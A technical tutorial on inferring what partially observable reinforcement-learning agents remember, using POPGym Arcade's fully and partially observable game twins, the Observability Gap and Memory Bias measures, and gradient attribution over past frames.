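# How to tell what a partially observable reinforcement-learning agent remembers from its value estimates and attributions over past observations

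## What it means for an agent to remember an observation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in a way that earns reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and collects a reward, which may be zero or negative. The current observation often leaves out something that matters, such as the speed of a ball in a still picture, a card now lying face down, or an object behind a wall. The agent then has to remember information from earlier observations, so designers give its network a memory. It is hard to tell which earlier observations a trained agent relies on, because its memory is typically a few hundred unlabelled numbers and it can perform well for reasons other than good recall.

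### Navigator and its vocabulary

A small grid game, Navigator, shows the problem clearly. It is one of ten Atari-style games in POPGym Arcade, which Wang, He and colleagues built to study memory (*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, 2026). The agent moves a cursor over a board that holds a treasure and blocks of TNT. It has five actions: a step in one of four directions, or opening the cell under the cursor. Every move brings a small penalty, and landing on TNT brings a large one and ends the game. The aim is to reach the treasure and open it in as few moves as possible.

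The game has two versions with the same rules, actions and image format. In the fully observable version, every frame shows the treasure, the TNT and the cursor. In the partially observable version, the first frame shows all three, and every later frame shows only the cursor.

The *state* of the game is everything that bears on what can happen next, here the positions of the cursor, the treasure and the TNT. The *observation* is what the agent receives at one time step, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels in the smaller format. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

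r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1; Wang and colleagues set it to 0.99.

Suppose each move gives a reward of −0.01, opening the treasure gives a reward of 1, and the treasure lies three cells to the right of the cursor with nothing in between. Moving three times and then opening the treasure gives a return of −0.01 − 0.0099 − 0.0098 + 0.9703, or about 0.94. The *Q value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards, so stepping right has a Q value of 0.94. Stepping left adds two moves and has a Q value of about 0.90. The *V value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy. For an agent that always takes its best action, it equals the largest Q value, here 0.94.

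An agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning starts from poor estimates and moves each one towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate at the next step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. In deep Q-learning, a neural network uses the pixels to produce a *value estimate* for each action. This estimate can be wrong, and it can vary with things that don't affect the true value.

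### When the current frame is not enough

A game has the Markov property when its present state and the action taken settle the odds of what comes next, whatever happened before. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes this as

P(S_{t+1} = s′ | S_t = s, A_t = a, S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, …) = P(S_{t+1} = s′ | S_t = s, A_t = a).

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. The agent sees the state. Fully observable Navigator is an MDP, so a player who joined halfway through could plan the best route from the current frame alone.

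A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process with a set of observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation in each state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Åström (1965) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). The underlying process is still Markov, but the agent no longer sees its state. Whether a game counts as partially observable can depend on how much of it the agent receives at once. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where one frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, and four consecutive frames show both.

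Partial observability is a harder problem in Navigator than in Pong. Suppose two boards differ only in where the treasure is, three cells to the right of the cursor on the first and three cells to the left on the second. From the second frame on, the partially observable game shows the same picture for both. A value estimate computed from that picture alone must be the same on both boards, although the true value of stepping right is 0.94 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Stacking the last four frames, the usual remedy in Atari games, stops helping at the fifth frame, when the first frame drops off the stack.

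The scores on the easy board are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that a network without memory averaged a return of 0.88 in the fully observable game and −0.20 in the partially observable one. A network with a GRU, a common type of memory, averaged 0.90 and 0.44. Five people who played both versions averaged 0.94 on each. The first frame evidently holds enough information to play well, but the trained memory recovered only part of the benefit.

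The way out is to let the policy and the value estimate depend on the whole trajectory of observations and actions, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t, which has the Markov property even where a single observation lacks it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, describe an equivalent and more compact form. The true Q value depends on the trajectory only through the *belief*, which is the probability b(s) of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

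b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′. In Navigator this update has little to do. The first frame puts all the probability on one arrangement of treasure and TNT, and each later frame supplies the position of the cursor. An ideal memory could keep the arrangement and drop everything else, including the list of past moves, since the cursor is on the screen anyway. Nothing in the training forces a network to be so economical.

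### How a network carries the past

Computing beliefs exactly requires the rules of the game and is usually intractable, so designers let the network learn its own way of condensing the trajectory. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a memory model is a function f that runs once per time step:

(ŝ_t, h_t) = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), with x_t = (o_t, a_{t−1})

The input x_t joins the current observation to the previous action. The network passes the *recurrent state* h_t to the next time step, and the first frame of Navigator can affect a decision twenty moves later only through this state. The rest of the network uses the *summary* ŝ_t to estimate values or choose an action at the current step. The two differ because h_t may hold a fact for later use that ŝ_t currently leaves out.

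In their Q-learning agents, convolutional layers first reduce the image, which is 49,152 numbers in the smaller format, to 512 features. Five more numbers encode the last action. Two recurrent layers with 512 units each process this combined input and output 256 numbers, from which the final layers compute the five value estimates. The network must discard much of its input along the way, and *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists the fixed size of the recurrent state as one of the persistent limits of such networks.

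Memory models differ in how they keep the past. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, blends old and new content entry by entry:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here h̃_t is the proposed new content, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and z_t is the gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state. Where the gate is close to 0, the old entry stays almost unchanged. A GRU could in principle store the treasure's position at the first frame and then keep the gate near 0 for those entries.

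A linear recurrent unit, or LRU, has no such gate. Its update is h_t = W_A h_{t−1} + W_B x_t, and both matrices are fixed after training, so an input from k steps ago reaches the present state after k multiplications by W_A. If W_A scales a component by 0.99 at each step, 82 per cent of it remains after twenty steps, compared with 12 per cent if the factor is 0.9.

A transformer instead stores two vectors for every step within a window, one to match against and one to read out. At each new step, it averages the stored readouts, giving more weight to steps that better match the current one. It can access the first frame as easily as the latest until the first frame leaves the window, after which it can no longer access that frame directly.

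Wang and colleagues also gave their agents a skip connection, which carries the features of the current frame around the memory model to the layers behind it. In fully observable Navigator the current frame is enough, so a network with the skip connection can ignore its memory and still receive the information it needs. Whether training leads the network to do so is an empirical question.

### Four claims in one phrase

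"Memory" has no agreed meaning in reinforcement learning. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers use the word for recall within one episode and others for skills that carry over between tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues also warn that researchers often credit an agent with memory because its network contains recurrence or attention, without isolating what the memory contributes. Navigator requires recall within an episode. Cherepanov and colleagues measure how far back such recall must reach by the *correlation horizon*, the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it, counting the current step as 1. A game in which every horizon equals 1 is an MDP. In partially observable Navigator, the horizon grows with each move because every decision depends on the first frame.

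Suppose an earlier frame showed a fact X, such as the position of the treasure. Even within one episode, "the agent remembers X" can mean four different things.

- X can be decoded from the recurrent state: some function of h_t recovers X better than the current frame alone would allow.
- The value estimate is sensitive to X: a small change to the earlier frame, with the rest of the trajectory left alone, changes the estimate for at least one action.
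- Behaviour depends on X: had the earlier frame shown something else, the agent would have acted differently.
- The task requires X: no policy that ignores X can earn the best possible return.

The rules of the task determine whether it requires X, so researchers can settle this before training any agent. The other three claims concern a particular trained network, and each needs different evidence. Researchers check decodability with a probe, a small model trained to predict the fact from h_t. They check sensitivity with gradients, and they check behaviour by changing past observations and watching what the agent does.

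A task can require an observation that the agent does not remember. Partially observable Navigator requires the first frame, but the memory-free network, at −0.20, cannot store it.

Conversely, an agent's sensitivity to past observations does not show that its task requires remembering them. In fully observable Navigator, the treasure is on the screen in every frame, so the agent does not need the first frame once the second has arrived. Wang and colleagues nonetheless traced a trained LRU agent's value estimates back to earlier frames. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) reports a similar result for CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the current observation is nearly sufficient. On average, the outputs of a GRU agent were sensitive to inputs about two steps back, and those of an LSTM agent, which has an older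 kind of gated memory, to inputs almost ten steps back. Both agents played close to perfectly, with normalised returns of 0.998 and 0.960.

An agent's value estimates can also depend on a past observation even when its choice of action does not. Suppose that the treasure in partially observable Navigator lies to the right and a block of TNT sits two cells above the cursor. The agent estimates 0.94 for stepping right and 0.88 for stepping up. If the TNT is erased from the first frame and the same moves are replayed, the estimates become 0.95 and 0.91. Both have changed, but the agent still steps right. Conversely, the gradient can be zero for an observation that does affect behaviour, because it measures only the effect of very small changes to the actual image. Dimming the treasure's pixels slightly may leave the value estimate unchanged, while moving the treasure across the board reverses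 the agent's route.

Finally, a fact that can be decoded from an agent's state may be of no use to the agent. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent Q-learning agents on the T-Maze, a close relative of Navigator. The first observation tells the agent whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent must remember this as it walks there. The researchers added randomly drifting variables that didn't affect the reward, then estimated how much information the recurrent state of a GRU carried about each part of the game. Information about the irrelevant variables fell during training. With four such variables, however, the state still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because the random drift contained much more information. The amount of information was therefore a poor guide to what the agent needed.

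### From recurrent Q-learning to attribution across time

Work on these questions grew out of attempts to give agents a working memory. The deep Q-network of the mid-2010s took the last four Atari frames as its input. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one of its layers with an LSTM and fed it one frame at a time. They tested it on Flickering Pong, which blanks the whole screen with probability one half at every step, and the recurrent network played well despite never seeing two frames together. On nine ordinary Atari games it did about as well overall as the stacked-frame network, though it scored much higher on Frostbite (2,875 points against 519) and much lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). They concluded that recurrence brought no systematic advantage in learning those games. They also looked for the frame sequences that most strongly activated individual LSTM units, and found units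 that responded to the agent missing the ball or to the ball bouncing off a wall. This was evidence of what the memory contained, but it didn't show how much the value estimates depended on that memory.

Explanation methods arrived a little later and concentrated on the present frame. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the current image and measured how far the policy and the value estimate moved. For the value estimate V, their score for a patch at position (i, j) was

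½ ( V(I_1, …, I_t) − V(I_1, …, I′_t) )²

where I′_t is the current frame with the patch blurred. Repeating this over the image produced a saliency map, a picture of which regions mattered. Their agents had an LSTM, but the blur never touched an earlier frame, so the maps could not show what the agent had retained. The team did make one preliminary test of memory, shrinking the LSTM's internal state by 1 per cent and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout the effect peaked just before the ball met the paddle. They were careful about this result, since an agent might be touchy about any disturbance at such a moment, and they suggested that understanding memory could take very different visualisation tools.

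For some years, researchers mostly judged agents' memory by comparing returns. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of POPGym Arcade, compared 13 memory models on 15 partially observable environments, the largest such comparison at the time. Returns show which model plays better, but not which observations that model used or whether its memory was the reason it did better.

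Work in 2025 and 2026 addressed that gap with attribution across time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues differentiated an agent's outputs with respect to each earlier observation and condensed the result into one number, the average distance into the past. Wang and colleagues instead kept the attributions as images, tracing the value estimate back to single pixels of past frames. The sample code on PyPI's *POPGym Arcade* page does this for the easy Navigator board with an LRU as the memory. Each of their games also has a fully observable version, in which the true value of an action depends only on the current frame, so they could run the method where the right answer is known in advance.

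## Compare the agent on fully and partially observable versions of one game

Researchers can measure how well an agent's memory makes up for missing information by training the same kind of network on two versions of a game, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it, and comparing the returns. The comparison only works if the versions are otherwise identical.

### Building the twins

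To make the two versions, a designer writes the game once and gives it two observation functions, each of which turns the game's state into an image for the agent. The rules, scoring and image size are the same in both versions. They differ only in how much of the state the image shows.

All ten games in POPGym Arcade come in fully and partially observable versions. They share the same five actions, and each has three difficulty settings and two image sizes, for a total of 120 configurations across both versions. According to the package's documentation, *POMDP Arcade Environments on the GPU*, a single argument, partial_obs, switches between the versions. The sample code there plays ten random moves of partially observable BattleShip, then continues from the same position in the fully observable version.

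A designer could hide so much of a game that even an agent with perfect memory couldn't recover the missing information. For each game, Wang and colleagues therefore explain how an agent that remembered every earlier frame could reconstruct what the fully observable version shows.

In BattleShip, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at cells to sink hidden ships. A hit earns a positive reward, the first miss on a cell earns nothing, and firing at the same cell again loses points. The fully observable version marks every cell the agent has fired at as a hit or a miss. The partially observable version shows the mark only for the cell under the cursor, and all other cells look untouched. An agent that remembered every earlier frame could reconstruct all the marks, so the fully observable version gives it no additional information.

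In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. One arrow shows the cart's velocity and another the pole's angular velocity, and a longer arrow means a higher speed. In the partially observable version, the cart and pole disappear after the first frame and the arrows remain. The cart's position at step t is its starting position plus the distance it has covered since:

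x_t = x_0 + Δ (v_0 + v_1 + … + v_{t−1})

Here v_i is the velocity at step i and Δ is the time between steps. The same sum over angular velocities gives the pole's angle. The agent can keep a running total instead of the old frames, but if it misreads an arrow, the error stays in the total.

In Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks at the bottom of the screen. In the partially observable version, each block has a 50 per cent chance of being visible in each frame. A block passes through 11 tiles before it reaches the agent, so the chance that it appears at least once on the way down is 1 − 0.5^11, or about 0.9995. One sighting is enough to work out where the block will land. The agent can recover slightly less of the hidden information than in BattleShip, because about one block in 256 stays invisible for its first eight tiles. That leaves little time to move, so even an agent with perfect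 memory might lose a few points.

Apart from Navigator, six games remain, and they follow the same principle.

| Game | What the partially observable version hides | How earlier frames restore it |
|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | The number of neighbouring mines on every cell except the one under the cursor | The agent saw each number when it opened the cell |
| CountRecall | All earlier cards, which the agent has to count | Each card appeared for one step |
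| AutoEncode | The sequence of cards that the agent has to play back in reverse | Each card appeared once while the agent was watching |
| Breakout | The ball while it moves down, and the tail that shows its velocity | The ball's earlier path gives its speed and angle, and its bounces are predictable |
| Tetris | Every block that has landed | Each block was visible at the moment it landed |
| NoisyPole | The cart and pole after the first frame, with random noise added to their motion | The arrows include the noise, so the running total still works |

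### How far back the reward depends on the past

The games differ in how far back the useful information lies. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give this distance an exact definition. Write h_{1:t} for the whole history up to step t, and h_{t−n+1:t} for the last n observations and the actions between them. The *reward memory length* of a game is the smallest n for which

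E[ r_t | h_{1:t}, a_t ] = E[ r_t | h_{t−n+1:t}, a_t ]

at every step, for every history and every action. In other words, the last n observations predict the next reward as well as the whole history does. The measure resembles the correlation horizon, but it concerns rewards rather than decisions. In partially observable Navigator it also stretches back to the first frame, which determines whether a step lands on TNT. In Skittles, frames from before a block appeared carry no information about it, so about a dozen frames are enough.

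A game's *transition memory length* is the same quantity for predicting the next observation. Ni and colleagues proved that the larger of the two lengths limits how far back an optimal agent needs to look:

l_mem(π*) ≤ l_value(π*) ≤ max(m_reward, m_transition)

The left side contains the memory lengths of the policy and its value function, for the optimal policy π* that uses the least history. The limit can be much higher than the memory length the policy needs. In Repeat First, a task from the original POPGym, the agent has to keep repeating its first observation, so the reward depends on that observation throughout the episode. But an agent that answered correctly last time can copy its last action, and Ni and colleagues put the policy's memory length at 2.

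Memory length also doesn't measure how much the agent has to store, as Ni and colleagues point out. In both a T-Maze and Navigator, the agent has to remember information from the first frame. In the T-Maze this is one bit, up or down, while in Navigator it is the position of the treasure and of every block of TNT.

An agent can also fail at a partially observable game for reasons other than poor memory. Ni and colleagues tested this with two T-Mazes. In the passive version, the agent sees a cue for which way to turn at its starting point. A perfect agent earns 1.0, and the best memory-free policy earns 0.5 by guessing. Transformer agents solved mazes that required remembering the cue for up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. The active version moves the cue one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to see it, and that step only helps it earn reward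 at the end. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. Because the transformers could remember for that long in the passive version, Ni and colleagues attributed their failure to credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward.

Using two versions of the same game does not entirely remove this complication, because hiding information can give the agent a reason to look for it. In partially observable BattleShip, moving the cursor back to check an old cell can be useful, while in the fully observable version it would waste a move. Navigator avoids this problem by showing the agent the first frame without requiring it to act.

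### Matching the format of the input

Earlier benchmarks also offered full and partial versions of a task, but often in different formats. POPGym's *Environment Quickstart* sets up a CartPole in which the agent receives two measurements, plus its previous action and a flag for the first step. The full state is a list of four measurements. Switching between them changes the network's input layer as well as the information the agent receives. Changing the input layer probably has little effect here, but it can have a large one when one version uses pixels and the other doesn't.

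*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks that include both strong and weak pairs. Its T-Maze uses the same four binary inputs in both versions, and the full version leaves the cue on. In its visual HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent receives a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels in the partial version and a list of 18 numbers in the full version. An agent given the image has to learn to interpret it as well as to remember, so a lower return could come from difficulty with either.

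The choice of network can make the comparison misleading in the same way. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots after masking either the positions or the velocities of the joints. More often than not, a recurrent agent with the masked input did better than a memory-free agent with the full state. The full state includes everything in the masked input, so the recurrent network must have learned better for some reason other than the information it received. For some tasks, Tao and colleagues then used a recurrent network for the full-state agent too, because it performed better.

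In response, they proposed choosing tasks that are *memory improvable*, meaning that agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less when other factors, such as the learning algorithm and network size, are roughly equal. The less informed agent's return is the floor and the better informed agent's return is the ceiling. A good memory should raise the return from the floor towards the ceiling. Their example is a Battleship game with three possible observations: the result of the last shot, the results of all shots so far, or the positions of the ships. A player with perfect memory can match an agent that sees all past results, but usually not one that sees the ships. An agent that sees all past results therefore provides the fairer ceiling for a test of memory, and POPGym Arcade's fully observable BattleShip shows exactly those results.

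Whether a task is memory improvable depends on the learner as well as the rules. Five people who played the easy version of AutoEncode averaged 0.79 with the cards visible and 0.28 without them. The memory-free network of Wang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.27 on the same two versions. The cards helped people, but the network never learned to use them even when they were visible, so there was no gap between its scores that memory could close.

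### The Observability Gap and Memory Bias

Wang and colleagues reduce the comparison to two numbers. Write F for a return on the fully observable twin and P for a return on the partially observable twin. A subscript m marks a network with a memory model, and a subscript 0 marks the same network without one. The *Observability Gap* is the return that an agent with memory loses when the game hides information:

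Gap = F_m − P_m

The *Memory Bias* is the effect of adding a memory where the game does not require one:

Bias = F_m − F_0

The definition of the Gap gives P_m = F_m − Gap, and the definition of the Bias gives F_m = F_0 + Bias. Together they give

P_m = F_0 + Bias − Gap

The return on the partially observable game is therefore the memory-free return on the fully observable game (F_0), plus the Bias, minus the Gap. F_0 is the same for every memory model, so any difference between two models' returns on the partially observable game comes from the Bias, the Gap or both.

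On easy Navigator, the network with an LRU scored 0.91 on the fully observable twin and 0.44 on the partially observable one, a Gap of 0.47. The memory-free network scored 0.88 on the fully observable twin, so the Bias is +0.03. Nearly all of the shortfall appears only when the treasure and TNT are out of sight. The memory-free network lost 1.08 when they were hidden, so the LRU still helped a great deal.

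The skip connection lets a network bypass its memory and play like the memory-free one, so a Bias of zero should always be achievable. A negative Bias therefore indicates a problem in training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

A large Gap could mean that the agent's memory is too small for the job, or that the agent did not learn what to keep during training. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) draws a similar distinction between an agent that cannot represent a good policy and one that can but fails to find it. In a control problem where the best memory-free policy can be calculated exactly, a standard learning method settled on a policy whose cost was 35 per cent higher than that of the best one. Most of the total loss came from failing to find the best policy.

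This comparison is also useful outside games. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) trained agents to set drug doses for simulated patients. Recurrent agents and agents without memory performed similarly when they could see the whole state. The recurrent agents did much better when the simulation hid the number of normal cells and added noise to the measurements. This suggests a small Bias and a real benefit from memory, but because both changes were made at once, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from remembering and how much from averaging out noise.

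### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues trained networks with seven memory models, and one network without memory, on every game and difficulty. The GRU, LRU and transformer work as described earlier. The MinGRU is a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the current input. The linear transformer replaces the transformer's growing store with a fixed-size matrix. The Gated Delta Network (GDN) also keeps a matrix and corrects its contents at each step. Test-Time Training (TTT) uses a set of network weights as its recurrent state and adjusts them by gradient descent as it plays.

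They trained the networks with PQN, a simple form of deep Q-learning that doesn't replay old experience or use a delayed copy of the network. Many Q-learning methods use both to keep training stable, so leaving them out removes two possible causes of differences between agents. They trained each network for 10 or 20 million steps and repeated every run with five random seeds.

The easy versions of the games give very different pictures of the LRU. All the values below are averages over the five seeds.

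| Game | Memory-free, full | Memory-free, partial | LRU, full | LRU, partial | LRU Gap | LRU Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| Skittles | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Breakout | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| CountRecall | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| MineSweeper | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 | +0.02 |
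| BattleShip | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NoisyPole | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Tetris | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| AutoEncode | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

In BattleShip, the LRU recovered almost all of the performance lost to hidden information. It scored 0.67 on the partially observable version, well above the average of 0.42 for five people. It recovered much less in Skittles, where an agent without memory already does fairly well by dodging the blocks it can see. The Gap is about zero in four games, either because the LRU mastered both versions, as in the two pole games, or because it learned almost nothing in either, as in Tetris and AutoEncode.

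To compare memory models overall, Wang and colleagues rescaled the returns of games that run from −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, then averaged across all games and difficulties. Applying the same procedure to their published returns gives these averages for the memory-free network and five of the memory models.

| Network | Full | Partial | Gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.23 | – |
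| LRU | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| GDN | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| TTT | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.26 |

In the paper's main example, the GDN and the MinGRU have almost identical returns on the partially observable games, at 0.469 and 0.471. The GDN's Gap is 0.090 smaller, but its Bias is 0.091 more negative, so the two differences cancel. Wang and colleagues conclude that the GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but does more harm in other ways.

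The scores for individual games support only part of that conclusion. On hard CartPole, the two models do about equally well with everything visible (0.91 for the GDN and 0.88 for the MinGRU), but the GDN does far better when the cart and pole disappear (0.87 against 0.54), which looks like better recall. On easy Skittles, the GDN scores 0.47 on the fully observable version and 0.28 on the partially observable one, while the MinGRU scores 0.80 and 0.39. The GDN therefore has the smaller Gap, 0.19 against 0.41, even though it plays worse on both versions. The two pole games account for a little over a quarter of the overall difference in Gap. Much of the rest comes from games that the GDN plays badly even when they are fully observable.

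TTT is a more extreme case. It has the smallest Gap in the table, which would rank it first on that measure alone, but it scores lower on the partially observable games than a network with no memory. An agent that has learned little doesn't have much return to lose when information is removed, so the Gap needs to be read alongside the return on the fully observable twin.

### Why the Bias is negative

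The average Bias is negative for all seven memory models. Wang and colleagues suspect that memory makes the network harder to train. They suggest that value smearing, in which value estimates depend on irrelevant past frames, may also be a cause, but say proving it would take further work.

Tetris complicates the result. On its easy setting, the memory-free network scored −0.23, while the memory models all scored about −0.99. Without Tetris, the LRU's average Bias would be about +0.02. The memory-free network's scores and standard deviations on the two Tetris twins also match to two decimal places at every difficulty, which is surprising for two games that show such different pictures. The Tetris results are worth checking before relying on them.

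The choice of training settings may matter too. The team used the same PQN settings for every network and chose them by testing the memory-free network, the MinGRU, the LRU and the linear transformer. The GDN, the transformer and TTT were not used to choose the settings, and they have the three most negative Bias values among the five memory models in the table. Tao and colleagues attribute other reports of memory hurting performance on fully observable tasks to differences in tuning and testing. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the linear transformer was used to choose the settings and still scored only 0.46 on fully observable easy Navigator, compared with 0.88 for the memory-free network.

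The pattern also appears with algorithms other than PQN. Wang and colleagues found a negative average Bias with PPO, a widely used method that learns a policy directly, on the easy versions of all the games. They also found it on three games with DQN, which, unlike PQN, replays old experience.

### When a Gap is misleading

An agent can have a small Gap because it fails on both versions of the game. On hard Navigator, the MinGRU averaged 0.13 on the fully observable twin and 0.09 on the partially observable one, a Gap of 0.04. The memory-free network scored 0.94 on the fully observable twin, which makes the MinGRU's Bias −0.81. The MinGRU could hardly play the game even when it could see the treasure, so its small Gap is not evidence of good recall. Its runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.45 on the fully observable twin. With five seeds, that gives the Gap a standard error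 of about 0.20, five times the Gap itself.

The Gap can also be negative. On medium BattleShip, the LRU scored 0.56 with all the marks visible and 0.64 with most of them hidden, a Gap of −0.08. On the hard setting, the Gap was −0.13. An ideal player could not do worse with more information, because it could always ignore the extra marks, so training must have gone less well on the fully observable version. One reason may be that the network has to learn from many more different images when all the marks are visible, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone. The memory-free network scored 0.39 on the same fully observable board, so the LRU had a Bias of +0.17 even though there was nothing to remember. As in Tao and colleagues' robot tasks, adding recurrence seems to have helped the network learn for reasons other than memory.

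These cases suggest looking first at the agent's score on the fully observable version. If that score is poor, we can infer little about the agent's memory from the Gap. If it is good and the Gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, as with the LRU on easy Navigator, the hidden information is hurting the agent's performance.

### Changing the size of the memory

A designer can also use the two measures to decide what to change. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the recurrent state and the number of recurrent layers. A larger state tended to reduce the Gap. Adding layers helped up to a point, after which the Bias became more negative. Wang and colleagues recommend enlarging the recurrent state when the Gap is large and shrinking the memory model when the Bias is strongly negative.

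They explain the effect of state size by suggesting that a small memory confuses different histories. In Navigator, for example, the agent might end up in the same recurrent state after seeing two boards with the treasure in different places, and would then have to act the same way on both. A larger state has more room to keep such histories distinct. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the team inferred it from returns and did not check the recurrent state for such confusion. A designer who follows the advice should also check that the return on the partially observable game goes up, since the Gap also shrinks when the agent gets worse at the fully observable one.

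Even a reliable Gap does not show which observations the agent relied on. On easy Navigator, the Gaps and Biases of the GRU and the LRU are within 0.01 of each other. The same returns could occur if one network remembered the treasure and forgot the TNT while the other kept an imprecise record of both, or if both remembered the whole board but planned poor routes across it.

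## Compute which past pixels move the value estimate

An attribution map shows how strongly each pixel of an earlier frame affects the current value estimates, so it can reveal differences between networks that their returns do not. The map is built from *gradients*. The gradient of an estimate with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the estimate changes as that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. Training also uses gradients, but those describe how the network's error changes with its weights, which stay fixed when the map is computed.

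### The procedure

For a Q-learning agent, the calculation has six steps.

1. Train the agent until its returns stop improving. The gradients of a half-trained network partly reflect the random weights it started with. When Greydanus and colleagues mapped a Breakout agent at intervals of ten million training frames, the early maps were unfocused.
2. Let the trained agent play without random exploration, and record every observation and action.
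3. Choose a step n before the end of the game. No reward follows the end, and Q-learning never trains the estimates for a finished game, so they are arbitrary.
4. Replay the recorded observations and actions through the frozen network, from the first step to step n.
5. Differentiate each of the five value estimates at step n with respect to every pixel of every frame up to that point.
6. Combine the five gradients into one number per pixel, and draw each frame's numbers as an image.

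The POPGym Arcade package includes code for this. Given the trained weights, the game, the memory model and a random seed, get_saliency_maps returns the gradients and the frames, and vis_fn draws them. The games restart automatically when they end, so a custom recorder should cut the recording there to avoid mixing two games. Wang and colleagues typically show ten frames in one row and their ten maps below. All ten maps are for the value estimates at the tenth frame.

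The calculation takes little compute because automatic differentiation finds the gradient of one output with respect to all the inputs in a single backward pass. Five passes, one per action, cover all ten frames, whereas changing the inputs one at a time would take 491,520 replays. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that the method requires differentiating only the agent's network, not the game.

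In the fourth step, it is easy to cut the gradient's path to past frames by mistake. The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues published with their Atari work loads the previous recurrent state as fixed numbers and differentiates only with respect to the current frame. This works for a map of the current frame, but the gradient for earlier frames would be zero whatever the agent remembered, because the software has no record of how those frames produced the state. To check the gradient, one can brighten one past pixel slightly, replay the game and compare the change in the value estimate with the change the gradient predicts.

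The replay also keeps the later frames and actions fixed. In a real game, a different first frame might have led the agent to move differently and see different things afterwards. The map leaves out that indirect effect and shows only how the first frame affects the value estimate through the memory.

Each map describes one moment in one game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically drew maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpreted them by eye. Choosing the seed and the step before looking at any maps reduces the risk of picking an example because it is striking, and averaging over many games reduces it further.

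### Following the gradient through the memory

The value estimate depends on the summary ŝ_n, which depends on the past frame o_t. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

∂Q(ŝ_n, a)/∂o_t = ∂Q(ŝ_n, a)/∂ŝ_n · ∂ŝ_n/∂o_t

The first factor is the effect of the summary on the value estimate, and the second is the effect of the old frame on the summary. Since a past frame can reach the summary only through the recurrent states, the second factor expands further. For t < n,

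∂ŝ_n/∂o_t = ∂ŝ_n/∂h_{n−1} · ∂h_{n−1}/∂h_{n−2} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂o_t

Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. From right to left, the factors describe how the frame changes the recurrent state at step t, how each update passes on some of that change, and how what remains affects the summary at step n. Nine updates lie between the summary and a frame ten steps back.

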